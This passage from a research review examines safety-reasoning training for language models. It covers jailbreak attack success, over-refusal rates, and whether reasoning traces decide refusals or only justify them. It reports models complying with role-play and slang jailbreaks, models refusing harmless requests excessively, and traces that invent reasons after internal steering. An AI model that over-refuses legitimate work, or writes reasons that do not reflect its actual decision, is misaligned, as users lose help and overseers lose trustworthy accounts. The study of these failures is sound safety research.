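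This experiment shows that refusals can improve without making a model less safe. It doesn't show that reasoning improves them, because both versions were reasoning models and differed in the kind of answer that training rewarded. In one printed example, o3 worked through the policy in its trace and then wrote only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." By contrast, after its stock thought, Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal model explained why the f-word might offend people and offered to suggest more respectful ways to express oneself.

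Developers can therefore improve refusals by rewriting the answers in their training data, whatever reasoning traces they use. Longer refusals add little to the average response length. If a helpful refusal is 70 tokens longer than a curt one and 1% of requests are harmful, the average increase is 0.7 tokens per request.

### Grading refusals as acceptable or not

Unlike most work on reasoned training targets, *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* also grades whether a refusal is acceptable. Its method, RATIONAL, trains a chat model to analyse a request's intent, ethics and possible harm before responding. The team trained Meta's Llama 3 8B and a 7B Mistral model on 3,465 reasoned refusals of jailbreaks and on responses to XSTest's questions, all written by the Llama model.

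The main test of quality was CoCoNot, in which a judge model applies criteria for an acceptable response that are specific to each type of request. The table gives the share of unacceptable responses to 392 requests that raise safety concerns. Circuit breakers, the comparison method, use representation rerouting.

| Chat model | Before | Circuit breakers | RATIONAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.7% | 17.6% | 1.0% |
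| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.0% | 0.5% |

On Mistral, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of role-play attacks from 67.4% to 4.4%, but the judge rated slightly more of the model's responses unacceptable than before. The method often blocks harm by making the response incoherent. A test of attack success would count an incoherent response as a successful defense, even if the user asked about something sensitive and needed a clear, supportive reply.

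RATIONAL's low rates of unacceptable responses don't show that reasoning improved the refusals. The study has no version trained on the same refusals without the reasoning, so the models may just have learned to write better answers. The test also doesn't penalize excessive caution. Models trained without reasoned responses to harmless questions did even better, with rates of 0.5% and 0.0%, although this training made Mistral refuse more harmless requests. Even the full method made both models refuse more harmless requests than they originally did.

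A further experiment does isolate some of the effect of reasoning, but on jailbreaks. Training Mistral on 3,000 reasoned responses to harmless requests, with no refusals, cut its compliance with harmful requests from 28.9% to zero when they were written in slang and from 67.4% to 11.1% when they were framed as role-play. Persuasive appeals worked about as well as before, so practice at reasoning can evidently help a model recognize harmful requests despite unusual wording, but not when they come with a plausible argument.

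#### Equal credit for curt and helpful refusals

Most of the studies that compare traces can't detect differences in refusal quality, because they measure attack success, which is the same for a curt refusal and a helpful one. In R1-ACT, the training examples for harmful requests have no visible answer, and a model that copied them perfectly would still have an attack success rate of zero.

RAPO's reward can discourage partial help. Its judge labels a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the model refuses, and as unsafe if the model doesn't refuse and provides related content. The judge could therefore score a response that gives harmless general information below one that only says "I can't help with that."

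A fairer comparison would pair each kind of trace with both curt and helpful refusals, then have people rate the replies for safety and usefulness. It would show whether identifying the harm in the trace also helps the model find something safe to offer, or whether the model offers only what it learned to offer from its training answers.

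## Does the trace decide the answer or justify it afterwards?

A model may use its trace to decide whether to refuse, or it may settle on an answer while reading the prompt and then write reasons for it. The output looks the same either way. If the trace only justifies the answer, users are waiting for text that doesn't affect the answer, although training on such text may still have made the model safer.

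Ri and colleagues at Princeton published the most detailed tests of whether the trace decides the answer in June 2026. They conclude that current reasoning models do very little real deliberating about safety. Their evidence is strong for the later parts of a trace but weaker for the first few sentences, where other studies find that the answer is still undecided.

### Predicting the answer before the trace

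The team tested four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless prompts of a kind models tend to refuse. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state (the numbers it computes at each token). The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the state at the first token of the trace. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally.

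A classifier given only the first word of the trace predicted the answer little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, just before the model started to write.

However, a probe can predict an answer before the model has decided on it. If a model always reasons its way to the same answer on a given prompt, the probe can learn to predict that answer even though the trace determines it. Similarly, a good lawyer can often predict a verdict from the case file, even though the trial still matters.

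A stronger test is to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a different choice, whether a model calls a tool. They could also predict the choice before the reasoning began. When they pushed the internal state towards the other choice, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained made-up reasons for the new choice.

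Models don't always decide early, however. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose between acting and abstaining. For the first three quarters of the trace, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than that of a text-only classifier. It reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the probe may only be detecting what the model has already written.

### Cutting the trace short

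Ri and colleagues next tested how much of a trace it takes to fix the answer. They generated eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If a share *q* of the eight answers are refusals, the score for that cut is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The score is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs, and 0.875 on average when each answer is a coin toss. All four models averaged below 0.2 after only 20% of the trace, and their scores fell further after that.

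So the prompt and the first fifth of the trace together nearly fix the answer. This doesn't show that the prompt alone fixes it, because a fifth of a long trace can be many sentences. The model also apparently had to answer right after the cut. If so, the agreement shows that the model had settled on an answer by then, but more thinking might still have changed it.

When the same models answered each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without, the majority answer stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, thinking mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 more willing to comply with harmful and harmless prompts alike, and made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both, so it didn't improve the models' judgement overall. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point changed little.

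Two other studies also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models, and in both the trace affected how safe the answers were. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and found that thinking increased harmful answers at every model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer.

The clearest sign that the trace can affect the answer comes from Ri and colleagues' own data. When they opened Olmo's trace with SafePath's phrase, "Let's think about safety first", compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The phrase couldn't have had this effect if the model's answers had been fixed before the trace began.

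### Changes of mind that change nothing

Traces often seem to switch between refusing and complying, as DeepSeek-R1's default traces did. To find out whether these switches matter, Ri and colleagues generated four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

1. Three leading AI models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral.
2. Wherever the trace switched sides, the team cut it once before the switch and once after.
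3. They sampled 100 final answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch. Of the switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. In Qwen3-8B, the average trace had 1.2 switches, but only 0.1 with a significant effect. Switches with a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

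The true share of empty switches may be somewhat lower. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a switch that exists only because of a wrong label can't affect the answer. The test also misses modest effects. By Miller's formula, if half of the answers before a switch are refusals, 100 answers on each side will reliably reveal only shifts of about 20 points or more.

The team measured whether the answer was settled just before each switch. A switch could come well into the trace, so an earlier sentence in the trace may have settled the answer.

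### How the first sentence can decide

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied those earlier sentences in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. They generated five traces for each of about 2,400 prompts, generated five answers from each trace, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace has no influence, answers from one trace should vary as much as answers from different traces to the same prompt.

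Answers from the same trace varied less than answers to the same prompt overall. In DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B model, the average standard deviation was 0.108 among answers from the same trace and 0.212 across all answers to a prompt. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.003 and 0.045.

Part of that drop is an arithmetic effect of averaging over small groups. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20, but the average within the five groups of five is only 0.08, even if the traces had no influence. Shuffling the answers between traces would show how much of the drop comes from this effect. The effect can't explain the near-total drop in gpt-oss-20b.

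Individual prompts give more convincing evidence. For a request about identity theft, two of the DeepSeek model's five traces led to full compliance in all ten new samples, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. The prompt was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the trace.

For prompts like this one, the DeepSeek model's outcome often depended on its opening sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues forced the model to start with a particular sentence and let it write the rest 15 times. They then tried the same sentences on DeepSeek's 7B model, which learned from the same teacher. The table gives average compliance scores.

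| Request | Opening of the trace | 8B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft…" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft…" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website…" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website…" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Insults about a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments…" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
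| | "the user is asking for help to come up with eight insulting comments…" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In these examples, the model refuses when it starts by describing somebody else's request and usually complies when it starts by treating the request as its own task. The pattern has exceptions, but it suggests that a few words of framing can affect the answer more than paragraphs of analysis. It may also explain why SafePath can have such a large effect with eight tokens.

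Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because different traces led to different answers, so the examples don't show how common such prompts are. For most prompts, every trace leads to much the same answer. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the answer formed more gradually over the trace. The team suggests that copying a teacher's traces may give a model the form of deliberation without all of its function, though the two models also differ in size.

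The two studies are compatible because the first sentence falls well within the first 20% of most traces. An answer can therefore depend on how the trace opens and still be almost fixed by the point where Ri and colleagues first cut the trace. Both studies cast doubt on whether the long middle of the trace affects the answer, at least in models like DeepSeek's.

### Recognising harm without refusing

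A model can also reason its way to the right conclusion and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports sound reasoning followed by unsafe answers, and faulty reasoning followed by safe ones. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a probe showed that some poorly aligned models kept a strong intention to refuse through most of the trace, then lost it in the last few tokens before the answer.

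*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical models, separates recognising harm from deciding to refuse. It translated the models' internal states into words. While the models were still reading, signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests they later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an intention to refuse appeared for only 5 of the 14 during reading, but for all 14 once the models began to write. In six other cases, the same signs of concern appeared without any sign of an intention to refuse, and the models complied. An early probe may therefore detect concern about a request before the model has decided whether to refuse it.

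Readable traces still help with monitoring, because a reviewer or a second model may spot unsafe intent before it causes harm. But Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that traces can be misleading.

### Retesting the trained defences

Most training methods in this field come with their authors' own tests. Ri and colleagues retrained the same four models with each of six of these methods and tested them all on the same prompts. The methods were STAR-1, R1-ACT, ThinkSafe, RAPO, SafeKey and STAIR. SafeKey adds training on the sentence in a STAR-1 trace that identifies the danger. STAIR combines structured safety reasoning with training on preferred and rejected responses.

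Each cell gives attack success, then over-refusal, for three of the models.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0% | 47.3 / 38.5% | 26.5 / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5% | 35.8 / 45.3% | 71.7 / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0% | 52.7 / 33.5% | 71.0 / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8% | 53.5 / 39.2% | 54.6 / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6% | 40.8 / 40.8% | 18.8 / 52.3% |
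| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0% | 55.4 / 53.4% | 44.0 / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3% | 47.5 / 38.8% | 26.4 / 68.6% |

None of the six methods reduced both attack success and over-refusal on any model. On Olmo, all six raised over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, every method reduced attack success but made over-refusal much worse. On gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 nearly tripled attack success and cut over-refusal by two thirds. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about safety, and retraining all its parameters on another model's traces may have overwritten some of that training.

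These results are a reason to be cautious about any claim that a method improves both measures. Many such claims rely on XSTest, which is too easy for current models. Untrained Qwen3-8B refuses only 1.1% of XSTest's harmless questions. Lee and colleagues reported 1.2% for the same model after ThinkSafe, while Ri and colleagues measured 44.6% on their harder harmless prompts.

The absolute rates don't describe everyday use, though. Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts because models do so well on the usual tests that it is difficult to compare them. Their harmful set combines 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts with 500 expert-written ones about national security and public safety. Untrained Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts but only 11.9% of AdvBench's plain requests.

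They also counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, even if the answer was harmless. Lee and colleagues counted only harmful answers and got 38.4% for the same untrained model on WildJailbreak. Under the first method, a model that learned to give safe partial answers to jailbreaks would look no safer than before.

Ri and colleagues' retraining may not match the original methods exactly. They trained ThinkSafe for one epoch instead of three. They also describe STAR-1's prompts as coming from a single dataset and its reasoning as GPT-4-style, whereas Wang and colleagues took the prompts from several datasets and the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. That could be a mistake in the description, but it leaves some doubt about which data Ri and colleagues used.

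A model's judgement can improve even if over-refusal rises. RAPO lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success by 52 points and raised over-refusal by 29 points, a trade-off some developers might accept. A fairer test would push the untrained model's internal states towards refusal until it refused 35% of the harmless prompts, as the RAPO-trained model did, and then compare attack success. If the RAPO-trained model still had lower attack success, the training would have taught it to better distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

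The team also repeated the probe and the change-of-mind test on the trained models. After training on external traces (STAR-1 and SafeKey), the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while the number of meaningful switches stayed about the same. After training on the model's own responses (ThinkSafe and STAIR), the answer remained as predictable as before, and the traces contained fewer switches of either kind. Training on external traces may give the trace more influence over the answer, but it may also just make the model's behaviour less consistent.

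### What training on traces changes inside the model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chat models on safety reasoning traces from larger reasoning models. When a trained model gave an unsafe answer, they sampled eight answers to the same prompt. In a large share of these cases, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers still contained reasoning, so the models had learned to write traces but not to reach the same decision every time.

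The paper attributes the unsafe answers to the model as it was before this training. When an answer was unsafe, the trained model's internal state at the last token was more similar to the original model's. The paper's remedy is to generate eight answers and keep the one whose state is least similar. On average, this lowered attack success on three tests by a relative 28% to 35%. It also lowered the models' accuracy by a relative 8% on grade-school maths and 11% on MMLU, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper describes.

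The similarity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the original model caused the unsafe answer. A helpful answer, harmful or not, may resemble the original model's writing more than a reasoned refusal does. The method did little for models with ordinary instruction training, which suggests that the inconsistency is related to learning to reason.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the training targets more directly in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models on the same 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones, with either plain responses or GPT-4o's reasoning before each response. A third version used preference training without reasoning, on a somewhat different set of responses. The table lists results for plain, reasoning and preference training, in that order.

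| Base model | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3 / 6.7 / 1.2% | 47.8 / 45.3 / 21.8% | 59.6 / 42.8 / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0 / 7.9 / 0.0% | 44.2 / 38.6 / 3.4% | 36.0 / 0.8 / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4 / 4.3 / 3.8% | 35.3 / 36.6 / 18.8% | 62.4 / 24.0 / 32.0% |

Compared with plain responses, reasoning lowered over-refusal on all three models. It also made them safer on StrongREJECT, though Qwen3 gained less. On WildJailbreak it made little difference, except for a modest gain on Gemma. These results are consistent with the retest, which compares trained models with untrained ones, because training on reasons can be better than training on bare refusals and still make a model refuse too much. Preference training without reasoning protected best against attacks.

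The team then looked at how each model represents refusal internally. At each layer, they subtracted the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a "refusal direction". In all three models, the directions from plain and preference training resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning training. The team also swapped internal states between harmful and harmless prompts to find the parts of the network that cause refusals, and reasoning training changed these too.

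A model that has learned to write a trace is about to start reasoning when it finishes reading a prompt, while the others are about to start an answer. That alone would make their internal states differ, which could explain some of these findings. But the Llama model sometimes refused direct requests without writing a trace, as it did when asked how to commit insider trading. Training on reasoning can evidently produce refusals that don't require the model to reason at the time.

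### Separating what training teaches from what the trace does

Training on reasoning traces could improve a model's answers even if the model later makes little use of its traces. To predict a trace that says a flatmate hasn't agreed to have their private messages read, the model has to notice whose messages they are and whether the owner consented. Bare refusals seem to teach shortcuts that don't require this. A model that has learned to notice consent may then be able to refuse immediately.

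This could explain part of SRG's advantage on unseen jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, but their experiment can't settle the question because it changed both what the models learned and what they wrote when tested.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes closest to separating the two possibilities. It replaced the model's written deliberation with a standard text that ended in a decision to refuse or comply, then let the model write only the reply. Even untrained models were perfectly safe when the text ended in a refusal. When it ended in a decision to comply, untrained models became very unsafe, but trained ones stayed far safer. The written decision therefore strongly affects an untrained model's reply, but training also changes the reply itself.

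A full experiment would train two copies of a model on the same requests and refusals, one with traces and one without, and test each in both modes.

| | Tested with a trace | Tested with the trace forced blank |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with traces | A | B |
| Trained without traces | C | D |

The difference between B and D measures the effect of training on traces, and the difference between A and B measures the added effect of writing a trace when answering. Suppose attack success is 10% in A, 15% in B and 40% in D. Training would then account for 25 of the 30 points between A and D, and a developer could omit most of the traces in deployment.

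A model that has always written a trace has not been trained on blank ones, which could make B look worse than it should. To avoid this, researchers could train both copies on harmless requests with and without traces, using a prompt setting to indicate which mode applies. The first copy would also need some harmful examples without traces, so that its training includes refusals in both modes.

The test prompts should include hard harmless requests and harmful ones that the model has to decode or piece together. More reasoning clearly helped when Fu and colleagues split a harmful request into scattered fragments, so the gap between A and B could be small for a plain request and large for an encoded one.
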